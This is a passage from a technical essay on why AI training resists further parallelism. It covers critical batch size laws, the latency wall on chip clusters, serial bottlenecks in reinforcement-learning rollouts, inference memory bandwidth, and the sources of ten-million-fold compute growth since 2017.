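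McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. They approximated the loss around the current weights by a quadratic function and worked out the best step size for a batch of B examples. A noisy gradient calls for a smaller step, because part of the movement is in a random direction. With the best step size, the expected fall in the loss from one step is

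improvement = largest possible improvement / (1 + B_noise / B)

The largest possible improvement is what an exact gradient would give, and B_noise is the gradient noise scale. Its full formula is

B_noise = tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG)

where G is the true gradient, Σ describes how the gradients of single examples vary around it, H describes the curvature of the loss, and tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. If the curvature is the same in every direction, H cancels out. The noise scale is then the total variance of the single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient. For the single weight above, that is 100² / 1², or 10,000. A batch of 100 would give about 1% of the largest possible improvement, a batch of 10,000 half of it, and a batch of a million 99%.

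Averaged over a whole run, the formula becomes a trade-off between S, the number of steps needed to reach a given loss, and E, the number of examples:

(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as E_min / S_min, where E_min is the number of examples needed with a very small batch and S_min is the number of steps needed with a very large one.

| Batch, relative to the critical size | Examples needed, relative to the minimum | Steps needed, relative to the minimum |
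|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.1 | 11 |
| Equal | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times | 11 | 1.1 |

Until the batch reaches a tenth of the critical size, using more chips to enlarge it reduces the number of steps and adds hardly any arithmetic. Enlarging the batch from the critical size to ten times that size cuts the steps by only 45% and multiplies the arithmetic by 5.5.

The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten on tasks ranging from reading handwritten digits to playing the video game Dota 2. It also helped explain why batches of over a million moments of play worked for Dota, while image classifiers could use only tens of thousands of images. The result of a Dota game depends on much more than any one action, so each example gives a very noisy gradient. On every task, the noise scale rose during training, because the true gradient shrinks as the model improves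 while the gradients from single examples vary about as much as before.

### Measuring it in language models

OpenAI used the noise scale when it trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues doubted that the noise scale was a good guide. The theory assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam. The simple version also assumes equal curvature in every direction.

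They measured the critical batch size directly, using what they call branched training. They took a checkpoint from partway through a run, started several copies with different batch sizes, and trained each on another 2 billion tokens. The critical size was the largest batch whose loss ended within 0.01 of the losses from smaller batches. Following theory for the Adam optimizer, they doubled the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, when they quadrupled the batch size. The method assumes a branch that has caught up after 2 billion tokens will not fall behind later.

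The team applied this to OLMo 1B and 7B, open models from the Allen Institute for AI with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. In both, the critical batch size was near zero at the start, rose quickly, and levelled off around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 16.8 million tokens. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower, and for the 7B model it did not follow the same trend. The noise scale explains why returns diminish, but is a poor way to choose a batch size for a language model.

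The critical batch size starts low and then rises, so it makes sense to start with a small batch and enlarge it during training. Merrill and colleagues trained OLMo 1B this way on 608 billion tokens, starting with 1,024 documents per batch and doubling the batch size after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. A final phase used another 50 billion tokens.

| Batch schedule | Approximate steps | Final loss |
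|---|---|---|
| 1,024 documents throughout | 157,000 | 2.549 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 89,000 | 2.543 |
| 4,096 documents throughout | 39,000 | 2.551 |

The growing batch needed 43% fewer steps than the small one and reached a slightly lower loss. But the small-batch model was a little better at predicting the correct answers to test questions, so the growing batch wasn't clearly better overall. The large fixed batch cut the steps by 75% and raised the loss by only 0.002, which suggests that exceeding the critical size early in a run does little harm. Differences this small could be due to chance.

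Meta had already enlarged the batch in stages when it trained Llama 3.1 405B.

### How it grows with the amount of data

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and counted the steps each needed to reach a target loss. They defined the critical size more strictly, as the batch size at which a run needs 20% more steps than it would if every doubling of the batch halved the steps. When they increased the model and the training data together, the critical size rose from about 380,000 tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest.

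They then changed the amount of data and the model size separately. Training the same 302-million-parameter model on more data raised the critical batch size about as much as changing both had, but training larger models on a fixed 3.1 billion tokens hardly changed it. A theoretical explanation is that once a network is wide enough, making it wider barely alters how its loss falls during training, so it should barely alter which batch sizes work.

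Their law for the growth with data, with both quantities in tokens, is

critical batch size ≈ 17.75 × (training tokens)^0.47

The study gives a coefficient of 22.91, with the batch measured in sequences of 512 tokens and the data in millions of tokens (a caption gives billions, but the forecasts beneath it fit only millions). With both measured in tokens, the coefficient becomes 17.75, the figure Epoch AI quotes, so the law is the same. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) quotes 22.91 as if it applied to tokens, which makes the batch about 29% too large.

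A hundred times as much data therefore raises the critical batch size about ninefold. Even if developers increase the batch size by the same factor, the run still needs about 11 times as many steps, which must happen one after another.

Bergsma and colleagues, at the chip company Cerebras, found an exponent of 0.462 and also found that model size made no difference. They used different data, a different learning-rate schedule and the 2018 definition of critical size. Such close agreement between two different set-ups is good evidence that the exponent is near one half, at least for small models.

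For 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Llama 3.1 405B used, the law gives a batch of about 28 million tokens and 540,000 steps. Meta's largest batch was 16.8 million tokens. A developer who wanted to finish sooner could go well beyond 28 million, because on the 2018 curve, a batch that needs twice the minimum number of examples is five times as large as one that needs 20% more than the minimum.

These figures depend on a long extrapolation, since the experiments behind the law used at most about 25 billion tokens, a six-hundredth of 15 trillion. If the law is right at 25 billion tokens but the true exponent is 0.462, the answer is 26 million. It would be 40 million with an exponent of 0.526, the highest Bergsma and colleagues got when they included all their runs.

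The levelling-off in the OLMo models is harder to reconcile with the law. If the critical size stays near 17 million tokens however long training continues, 28 million is too high. However, one study measured the best batch size at a given moment, and the other measured the best single batch size for a whole run. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the curve they measured would produce such a law.

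Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, took another approach and modelled the loss as a sum of separate terms for model size N, batch size M and number of steps K:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / M^β + C / K^γ

Here E is the loss that would remain at unlimited scale, and the other letters are constants fitted to data. Enlarging the batch shrinks only the third term, so a run with too few steps keeps a high loss however large its batches are. The batch size that minimises the loss for a given number of tokens grows as that number to the power 0.566. For 15 trillion tokens, the best batch size is about 19 million tokens, close to what Meta used. One flaw in the fit is that E came out near zero on the main set of runs, which would mean a large enough model could predict text perfectly.

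### More tokens, smaller models

If the critical batch size depends on the amount of training data and hardly at all on model size, a small model trained on many tokens can use larger batches, and therefore more chips, than a big model trained on few. Bergsma and colleagues found that when both used large batches, models with 266 million parameters and 80 tokens per parameter did better for the time and compute they took than models with 610 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. Training on 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of compute when time doesn't matter.

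This result assumes that developers can speed up training only by splitting the batch. If they could also split every matrix without overhead, a step would take the same time for any size of model, and the fastest way to reach a given loss would be to train a larger model on fewer tokens. Real clusters fall between these two cases.

### Learning rates and optimisers

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found cases where a larger batch needed fewer tokens to reach the same loss, which the 2018 trade-off implies cannot happen. They studied a popular schedule that keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end. During the constant phase, small batches were ahead at first, but large ones later overtook them. They conclude that the idea of a critical batch size does not hold in this phase, and they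 replace it with a minimum batch size for each loss and a best batch size, both of which rise as the loss falls.

Their experiments used the same learning rate for every batch size, which may explain much of the crossing. Small batches give noisier updates, and without a lower learning rate that noise eventually keeps the loss from falling further. Zhang and colleagues also kept the learning rate constant, but they averaged the weights over recent steps to smooth out the noise, and small batches stayed efficient.

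Zhou and colleagues also tested a growing batch on two larger designs. The batch grew from 2 to 4, 5 and then 6 million tokens, changing every 125 billion tokens, and gave a lower loss than a constant batch of 4 million. Over 500 billion tokens, this schedule takes about 12% more sequential steps than the constant batch.

The language-model experiments since 2024 all used Adam or its close relative AdamW, and another optimiser might make better use of a large batch. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis of a simplified loss, where preconditioning (rescaling the gradient to account for curvature) raised the critical batch size. In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought optimisers that use curvature might raise it greatly, but doubted that such methods would ever be practical for the largest runs.

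Muon is the most relevant recent candidate. Adam rescales the update for each weight separately, while Muon adjusts the update for a whole weight matrix so that a few directions don't dominate it. In experiments by Zmushko and colleagues, late gradients did far less harm with Muon than with AdamW. This is indirect evidence that Muon may also tolerate larger batches, because with both late gradients and larger batches, chips compute a gradient using weights that don't yet reflect other gradients they could have waited for.

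### From tokens to chips

An H100 needs at least about 300 tokens at a time to multiply by a large weight matrix efficiently, so a batch of 28 million tokens divides into about 90,000 pieces of that size. A pipeline needs about twice as many pieces as stages to avoid idle time, so roughly 45,000 chips could work on the batch at once if each held whole matrices. Sharing each matrix among eight chips raises that number to about 360,000.

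This is an upper estimate because it leaves out the time chips spend exchanging data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that includes this time. For a run of a given size, it searches for the smallest cluster that can finish within three months and the fastest way to divide the work.

Larger runs become less efficient in the simulator because the number of chips grows faster than the work in each step. Suppose training compute increases a hundredfold, with the same type of chip and the same three-month duration. The run then needs 100 times as many chips. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model and the data each grow tenfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that batch size grows in proportion to compute to the power 1/6, or about 2.2-fold, so each step contains about 22 times as much arithmetic. Each chip's share of a step falls to roughly a fifth, so it multiplies smaller matrices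 and spends more of its time moving data.

With H100s in servers of eight, joined by an ordinary data-centre network, utilisation starts to fall when a training run reaches about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The researchers count it as falling once chips drop below 80% of the speed that one GPU can sustain by itself. Finishing a run of that size in three months would take about 2.6 million H100s, even at peak speed. The older A100 has a slightly higher limit, 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because the H100 improved arithmetic speed more than data movement.

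A better network helps, but mainly in combination with lower latency:

| Hypothetical cluster of H100s | Where utilisation starts to fall |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All latencies ten times lower | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Fastest links between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |

Larger batches would raise the limit without changing the hardware. Under the law from Zhang and colleagues, batch size grows as compute to the power 0.235 instead of 1/6. Epoch AI reports that using this law in the simulator moves the fall in utilisation from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

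A developer with enough money could use more chips than this limit, but training would become more wasteful. When bandwidth is the bottleneck, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect ten times as many chips to typically make training about five times as fast.

### The latency wall

Latency sets a limit that buying more chips can't remove. Starting a matrix product, running it and sending on the result takes some minimum time, however many chips share the work. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix product on an A100, even with tiny matrices. Messages between GPUs also take microseconds, so their analysis uses 9 microseconds for the product and communication combined.

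The rest of the calculation needs only the length of the chain. A model with N parameters, trained on 20N tokens in batches of B tokens, takes 20N / B steps. In their simplified model, each layer has two matrix products in sequence. A forward and a backward pass through all the layers therefore take 4 × layers products, one after another. Multiplying the steps by the products in each step and by the latency gives the shortest possible run:

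shortest time = 80 × N × layers × latency / B

Setting this equal to the time available and solving for N gives the largest model that can finish:

N = (time × batch) / (80 × layers × latency)

Three months is about 7.9 million seconds. With batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds, N comes to about 365 trillion parameters, which Epoch AI rounds to 400 trillion. Training such a model on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP and nearly 2 billion steps, and each step would have to finish in 4.3 milliseconds to fit in the three months. By comparison, Llama 3.1 405B took about 1.1 million steps of several seconds each.

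At this point, adding chips has no effect. Latency starts to leave chips idle earlier, at about a ninth of this compute, because the schedule that keeps every chip busy is slower than the one that finishes soonest. Latency hardly matters in current runs, because a typical matrix product takes 1 to 10 milliseconds, more than a hundred times as long as the delay.

Real transformers have longer chains of sequential matrix products than the simplified model. Each Llama layer has about six in sequence, which by itself would cut the largest model to a third of its size and the compute to a ninth. But Meta also used batches of 16.8 million tokens, about four times the 4 million assumed here. With both changes and Llama's 126 layers, the compute limit comes out at about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, which is close to the original figure by coincidence.

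### The forecast of trouble within three years

In late 2024, Epoch AI forecast that training runs would reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the scale at which utilisation starts to fall, in around three years. It put the largest known run at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and said training compute was growing by a factor of four to five each year. By those figures, the 400-fold increase would take somewhat longer than forecast, 3.7 years at fivefold annual growth or 4.3 years at fourfold, which puts the date between mid-2028 and early 2029.

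Two years of growth at those rates would bring the largest run of late 2026 to about 10²⁷ FLOP, still 16 to 25 times below the limit. Developers' disclosures about their clusters also suggest plenty of room. Meta has tested its training software on 98,000 GPUs. If each ran at the 400 trillion FLOP/s that Meta measured for Llama, and 80% of the time were productive, three months of training would come to about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about an eightieth of the limit. Newer GPUs are several times faster, but the same number of them would still fall short of the limit. The forecast therefore hasn't been properly tested yet, and developers publish too little about their largest runs to show how close they are to the limit.

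The limit may have changed since 2024. It applies to servers of eight GPUs, and companies now link 72 GPUs or thousands of TPUs directly, which could raise the limit by letting more of the traffic use fast links. But newer chips, like the H100 before them, have gained arithmetic speed faster than bandwidth, which could lower it.

Cost may stop developers before physical limits do. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at the September 2024 rental price of about $3.50 an hour for an H100.

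### Which assumptions matter most

The compute at the latency wall depends on the square of every quantity in the formula for N. Halving the latency or the number of layers would make the largest possible run four times as big, and so would doubling the batch size or the training time. The estimate of the largest run is therefore uncertain by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

Latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant hardware property since 2017. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think anything like present technology could reduce it at most about tenfold, which would raise the wall a hundredfold. Longer runs are also unattractive, because a model that takes more than six months to train risks being out of date when it is finished.

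How fast the batch can grow matters much more. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also tried a law from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in which the batch grows with compute to the power 0.33. Under that law, utilisation falls at 3 × 10³³ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸, but they considered it rather optimistic. Later evidence supports their caution. If data grows with the square root of compute, DeepSeek's law requires the batch to grow with data to the power 0.66, while both direct measurements of the critical batch size found exponents below 0.5 in their main fits. The limit of 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP based on Zhang and colleagues is more plausible, if their law holds for runs far larger than those used to test it.

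Researchers know less about depth. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the number of layers grows with model size to the power 0.27, nearly as fast as the batch size they assume, so the two effects almost cancel. They took that figure from the shapes of models in a 2022 study, which did not test whether other shapes would work better. Zhang and colleagues enlarged a model from 151 million to 604 million parameters, once by making it wider and once by making it deeper, and both versions benefited equally from larger batches. If wide, shallow models can also match the quality of deep ones at large scale, developers could keep the number of layers roughly constant and raise the limit by many orders of magnitude.

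## What changes when models learn by trial and error or reason at length?

In pre-training, the text already exists, so a transformer can learn from every position at once. Developers then usually train a language model further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did. The model has to write each attempt, called a rollout, one token at a time.

### One step of reinforcement learning

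In each step, the model first writes rollouts for a batch of tasks, such as maths problems or bugs to fix. The computer then scores the rollouts. *WAR* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including rule-based checks, running the model's code in an isolated environment, and asking another language model to judge. Finally, the optimiser changes the weights to make the better rollouts more likely.

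A common method, GRPO, has the model try each task several times and compares the attempts:

advantage = (score − average score for the task) / standard deviation of those scores

If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73, and each of the others has −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the successful attempt more likely and those in the others less likely. If all four succeed or all four fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

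The weight update parallelises as well as pre-training does, because the rollouts are finished texts by then. The rollouts can also run in parallel, on as many chips as the developer has. But in synchronous training the weights cannot change until every rollout is finished, so each step takes at least as long as its slowest rollout.

### The serial floor

Suppose the longest rollout in each step has 100,000 tokens and the model generates 100 tokens per second. The rollout takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, and 1,000 such steps take about 12 days. Extra chips can run more rollouts per step, which makes the gradient less noisy, but they do not shorten the steps if the generation speed stays the same. At this pace, the 1.1 million steps of Llama 3.1 405B's pre-training would take 35 years.

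Many tasks also involve waiting for something other than the model. If the model runs a five-minute test suite ten times during its longest rollout, the step takes 67 minutes instead of 17, and 1,000 steps take 46 days. If each step had to wait a day for a laboratory experiment, 1,000 steps would take nearly three years, and faster chips would hardly help.

Most rollouts are much shorter than the longest one, so most chips finish early and wait. Hu, Liu and colleagues (*DORA*, 2026) found that the longest 1% of answers were more than ten times as long as the median answer, both on a public set of maths problems and in their company's own training. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports an average of 2.8 extremely long answers per batch of 128, or about 2%. If they occur at random, about 16 batches in 17 contain at least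 one.

Hu and colleagues report that generating rollouts takes 50% to 80% of the time in a training step. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that the waiting will get worse as models reason for longer.

### Updating the weights without waiting

In asynchronous reinforcement learning, some chips generate rollouts continuously while others update the weights whenever enough rollouts have arrived. *AREAL*, a 2025 system of this kind, trained models up to 2.77 times as fast as synchronous systems with the same number of GPUs, and the final models performed as well or better.

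By the time a long rollout is finished, however, the weights that produced it are out of date. The usual correction is to multiply each token's contribution to the gradient by the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. A token whose probability has risen from 20% to 30% counts 1.5 times as much.

These ratios can become extreme if the correction applies to whole rollouts. If each of a rollout's 10,000 tokens has become 0.1% more likely, the whole rollout has become about 22,000 times as likely and could dominate the gradient. Developers therefore often cap the ratios. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that large ratios make the gradient noisier, and that capping each rollout's ratio separately leaves a bias that does not disappear with more rollouts per task.

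Discarding the most outdated rollouts is simpler, but the most outdated ones tend to be the longest. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) warns that discarding them may disproportionately remove harder problems.

Hu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Meituan, built a system that uses several versions of the weights at once. A long rollout continues with the version that started it, while new rollouts use the latest weights. As rollouts on the older versions finish, the system reassigns their chips to newer versions. When training a model with 32 billion parameters on 128 GPUs, the system processed 2.12 times as many tokens per second as synchronous training. Rollout generation alone was up to 8.2 times as fast, but the other stages still took time.

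In a 100-step test, the model's average score during training stayed close to that of synchronous training, while two other ways of reducing the wait ended with lower scores. The test was short, and all the methods ran in the team's own software, which may have suited some better than others.

Meituan also used the system on 4,096 chips to train a model with 560 billion parameters. Rollouts were 3.6 times as fast as in its synchronous system on mathematics and reasoning with tools, and up to 6.2 times as fast on tasks for agents, which take many actions in pursuit of a goal. On simulated customer service for a telecoms company, the model's score rose from 47.6 to 99.3. These results are good evidence that asynchronous training works at scale, but they don't establish that it produces models as good as synchronous training would, because there was no synchronous run of the same model to compare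 with.

Asynchronous training reduces the minimum serial time but does not eliminate it if developers limit how outdated a rollout may be. In Meituan's system, a rollout must finish before the weights have been updated a fixed number of times, which was three in the 100-step test. Three steps must therefore take at least as long as the longest rollout. With 17-minute rollouts, 1,000 steps would take at least four days instead of 12. A higher limit would reduce the minimum further but could make learning less stable.

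### Cutting rollouts short or pausing them

Another option is to start more rollouts than the step needs and drop the slowest. This biases training towards short answers, and Hu and colleagues argue that the long ones are often the most valuable because they contain the most intricate reasoning. *TAILROLL* (2026) describes a more selective rule, which stops a slow rollout only once enough other attempts at the same task have finished to estimate the task's average score.

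Developers can also pause long rollouts, update the weights, and resume. The model then has to recompute the keys and values for everything it has already written, because the old ones came from the old weights. Different versions of the model also write different parts of the same rollout. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which presents a model for scientific work, nevertheless uses this method and corrects for the change in weights.

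*Part II* (2025), which describes the ROLL Flash system, recommends running extra environments for tasks that use tools, so that a slow environment does not delay the rest.

### Writing the same rollout faster

Some teams keep training synchronous and try to speed up the slowest rollouts instead. WAR describes synchronous training as more stable and easier to debug and reproduce.

The most common technique is speculative decoding. A smaller model or another fast method proposes the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, just as it processes known text in parallel during training. If the main model accepts the first three of four proposed tokens, it replaces the fourth with its own, so one pass yields four tokens instead of one. This check can preserve the main model's probabilities exactly, so the rollouts need no correction.

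In *BubbleSpec* (2026), when chips finish early, they draft rollouts for the next batch, and the updated model later checks the drafts. *TailSieve* (2026) instead predicts which tasks will need long answers from whether earlier attempts were unfinished at a cutoff. It sends those tasks to copies of the model that handle fewer requests at once. This made generation up to 1.67 times as fast, or 2.59 times with speculative decoding.

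### Why memory limits the speed

Writing one token at a time involves so little arithmetic for each weight that memory bandwidth sets the speed. If the chip writes a token for each of several users in the same pass, it reads the weights only once. It still has to read the keys and values of each user's text separately, so

time per token = (bytes of weights + users × bytes of keys and values per user) / bandwidth

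Suppose a model has 31 billion parameters of one byte each, and each user's text needs 3 gigabytes of keys and values. On one Rubin GPU, with 19.2 terabytes per second of bandwidth, the formula gives these upper limits:

| Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 565 | 565 |
| 8 | 349 | 2,800 |
| 32 | 151 | 4,800 |
| 80 | 71 | 5,700 |

Going from one user to 32 increases total output more than eightfold. Going from 32 to 80 adds less than a fifth, because the GPU now spends most of its time reading keys and values. A few more users would fill its memory.

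Real systems have the same trade-off. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* gives results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on NVIDIA's B200 GPUs. Each GPU produced 255 tokens per second when each user received 75 per second, but only 117 when each user received 100. Giving each user text a third faster therefore cut each GPU's output by more than half.

Developers face the same choice in reinforcement learning. Running many rollouts on each chip produces the most training data, while running few shortens the slowest rollout. Spreading the model over more chips can also speed up a long rollout, because it adds memory bandwidth. Hu and colleagues say that more compute cannot speed up a long rollout, but this is true only of the added arithmetic. The adaptive tensor parallelism paper uses the added bandwidth by changing how chips share the model when only a few long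 rollouts remain.

As more chips share a model, latency eventually replaces bandwidth as the limit on how fast it can write. A forward pass through Llama 3.1 405B requires about 750 matrix multiplications in sequence. If each took at least 9 microseconds, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate for GPUs, the model could write a response at no more than about 150 tokens per second without speculative decoding, however many chips it used.

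Better software can reduce these delays. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes TileRT, which combines all the operations for generating text into a single program that stays running on the GPU. It generated up to 500 tokens per second per user with a 744-billion-parameter model. Memory latency is harder to reduce. It has not improved between recent GPU generations, while bandwidth has grown two- to threefold each time.

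### Chips for generating text

NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX rack stores model weights in SRAM on its chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, its 256 chips have a combined memory bandwidth of 40 petabytes per second, about 2,000 times that of a Rubin GPU. The rack generated 3,431 tokens per second with a 31-billion-parameter model. The next-fastest public service generated 870, but it was sharing its hardware among many customers, while the LPX handled one request at a time.

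The drawback is that each chip holds only about 500 megabytes, so storing this fairly small model takes about 62 chips, while one Rubin GPU could hold nine copies of it. Those 62 chips could read all the weights about 300,000 times per second, so memory bandwidth cannot have limited the rack to 3,431 tokens. Most of the remaining time presumably goes into passing results from one operation to the next.

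Since memory and communication matter so much, FLOP/s is a poor measure of how much text the world's chips can generate. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* introduced an index that accounts for arithmetic speed, memory and communication. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* uses this index and chip sales to estimate that capacity for running agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while the chips' capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew by a factor of only 2.6.

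Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, say agents' long tasks now account for most of the text AI services process. Epoch AI's *is a compute crunch coming* estimates that total demand is growing about tenfold a year, though it calls its estimates highly uncertain. Supply may not keep up, because a shortage of high-bandwidth memory is limiting chip production (Li and Bye, 2026, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*).

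### Longer reasoning or more attempts?

A developer with more chips can have a model make many attempts at a problem at once. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that parallel attempts are not enough for many important problems, which need longer chains of dependent steps. In their Sudoku example, a solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but each blank in a hard puzzle depends on others. Many easy puzzles may take as much work as one hard one, but more processors speed up only the easy ones.

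They define a problem as parallel if it can be solved by circuits whose depth grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's length and whose width grows as a fixed power of that length. This definition allows more depth than a single pass through a transformer, which has a fixed number of layers. They call all other problems inherently serial, and argue that these include, in general, predicting colliding particles, choosing a sequence of actions and answering maths questions.

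The argument relies on a widely believed but unproven conjecture that some problems an ordinary computer can solve efficiently are inherently serial. It also concerns the hardest cases, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may solve most practical cases or give a good enough approximation.

They also cite experiments by other researchers. On four sets of maths problems, models that wrote one long chain of reasoning did better than models that used the same number of tokens for several shorter attempts and took the most common answer. On a set of difficult science questions, voting among shorter attempts stopped helping, while longer reasoning kept improving accuracy until the text reached the model's maximum length.

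But voting is a weak way to use many attempts. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. With a reliable checker, such as a test suite or a program that verifies proofs, one correct attempt is enough. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts. The comparison by tokens also leaves out time. Sixteen attempts of 1,000 tokens each, run in parallel, can finish in about a sixteenth of the time that one chain of 16,000 tokens takes.

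Even with a perfect checker, many attempts cannot replace a long chain if success requires guessing every step correctly. With a 50% chance at each step, a ten-step problem takes about 1,000 attempts on average, and a 100-step problem takes about 10³⁰. A model that can work out each step from the previous one needs only 100 steps to solve the longer problem. Liu and colleagues note this exponential growth in the number of attempts.

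The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the hypothesis. Longer reasoning worked better than voting on the problems tested, and theory gives good reason to expect that some problems need it. We don't know how many useful tasks are like this, and the experiments did not compare long reasoning with many attempts and a good checker. Reinforcement learning needs both many attempts, to find successes, and long rollouts, for tasks that take many steps.

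If the hypothesis is right about the tasks developers care about most, rollouts will keep getting longer, and so will the minimum time needed to run their sequential steps. Liu and colleagues call for faster processors with lower latency as well as more parallel ones. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) describes training an inherently serial network on current hardware as close to the worst case, because the chips spend much of their time accessing memory and starting many small operations.

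## Why does parallel training favour larger scale?

Google's base transformer of 2017 took about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train. Seven years later, Llama 3.1 405B took more than ten million times as much. A common explanation for this growth is that neural network training can run in parallel. Processors stopped getting much faster at serial work in the mid-2000s, so only programs that could use many processors at once kept gaining from new hardware. Developers could therefore get more training compute by buying more chips, and they did so because more compute gave better models.

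The claim about hardware is well supported. However, parallelism does not imply that more compute gives better models, and recent disclosures from the AI company Anthropic complicate that claim.

### Faster chips are more parallel chips

For decades, smaller transistors could switch faster at a lower voltage, so each generation of chips ran at a higher clock speed without getting much hotter. This ended when voltages became so low that transistors leaked too much current. Intel sold a 3.8 gigahertz processor in 2004, and the fastest desktop processors of the 2020s reach about 6 gigahertz. If clock speeds had doubled every two years since 2004, they would now be about 8,000 gigahertz.

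The power a chip uses is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage. A faster clock needs a higher voltage, and if voltage rises in proportion to speed, power grows with the cube of the speed. Two arithmetic units at half speed would then do as much work as one at full speed while using a quarter of the power. Real chips can't lower their voltage that far, but designers still get more arithmetic per watt by adding units than by raising the clock speed.

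The P100, the NVIDIA GPU that trained the 2017 transformer, ran at about 1.5 gigahertz and could do about 7,000 FLOP per clock cycle. The H100 runs at about 1.8 gigahertz and can do about 540,000 FLOP per cycle, though with lower-precision numbers. A program with a single chain of dependent steps would gain little from moving to the H100, because the clock is only about a quarter faster.

### Where the ten-million-fold growth came from

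Four quantities determine how much arithmetic a run does:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

The middle two can be combined into the speed each chip actually reaches.

| | Base transformer, 2017 | Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8 | 16,384 | 2,048 times |
| Speed reached per chip, trillion FLOP/s | 9.5 | 400 | 42 times |
| Time | 12 hours | 67 days | 134 times |
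| Training compute, FLOP | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.6 million times |

The 67 days are calculated from the other figures, but Epoch AI puts the actual duration at 72. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for 47% of the growth, extra time for 30% and faster chips for 23%. The 2017 figure assumes the GPUs ran close to peak speed. If they reached only 40% of peak speed, as Meta's did, speed per chip grew about 100-fold.

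The base transformer also had an unusually short training run. Google trained a larger version on the same eight GPUs for 3.5 days. If growth is measured from that larger version, chips account for 53% of it and training time for 21%.

Developers can't keep lengthening their runs, because a run mostly keeps the chips and methods it started with while newer ones appear. Suppose the effective speed available to a developer grows by a factor of g each year. A run of T years that has to end on a certain date must start T years earlier, at a speed lower by a factor of g^T, so

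effective compute ∝ T / g^T

This is highest when T = 1 / ln g. If bigger clusters, better chips and better methods together quadruple the effective speed each year, the best run lasts about nine months, or about five months if they multiply it by 12. Epoch AI considers runs of more than a year unlikely for much the same reason.

Utilisation has a limit too. Extending a run like Llama's to a full year and raising utilisation from 40% to an impossible 100% would multiply its compute by about 14, which is less than two years of growth at the recent rate. Any further increase has to come from more chips or faster ones, and chips get faster mostly by doing more work in parallel.

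### Why bigger runs were worth buying

Parallelism makes a larger computation possible in the same time, but developers still need a reason to want one.

Scaling laws gave developers of language models a reason to train at larger scale. The 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues found that if developers choose the size of the model well, the loss is proportional to training compute to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and ten million times lowers it by about 55%. The returns diminish steeply, since each further 11% reduction requires ten times as much compute as the last. The law must also fail eventually, because no model can predict text perfectly.

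Such a law meant that a company that could raise more money could buy a predictable improvement within a few months. Otherwise, developers could have used parallel chips just to train the same models sooner or more cheaply.

The law describes loss, but a lower loss doesn't always mean a more capable model. Of two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss after pre-training than o3 (0.876 versus 0.902), according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on data that Anthropic and OpenAI released. But o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index, which combines many tests, while GPT-4.5 scored 137. The main difference was reinforcement learning, which also uses compute but doesn't affect the pre-training loss.

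### How fast the hardware has grown

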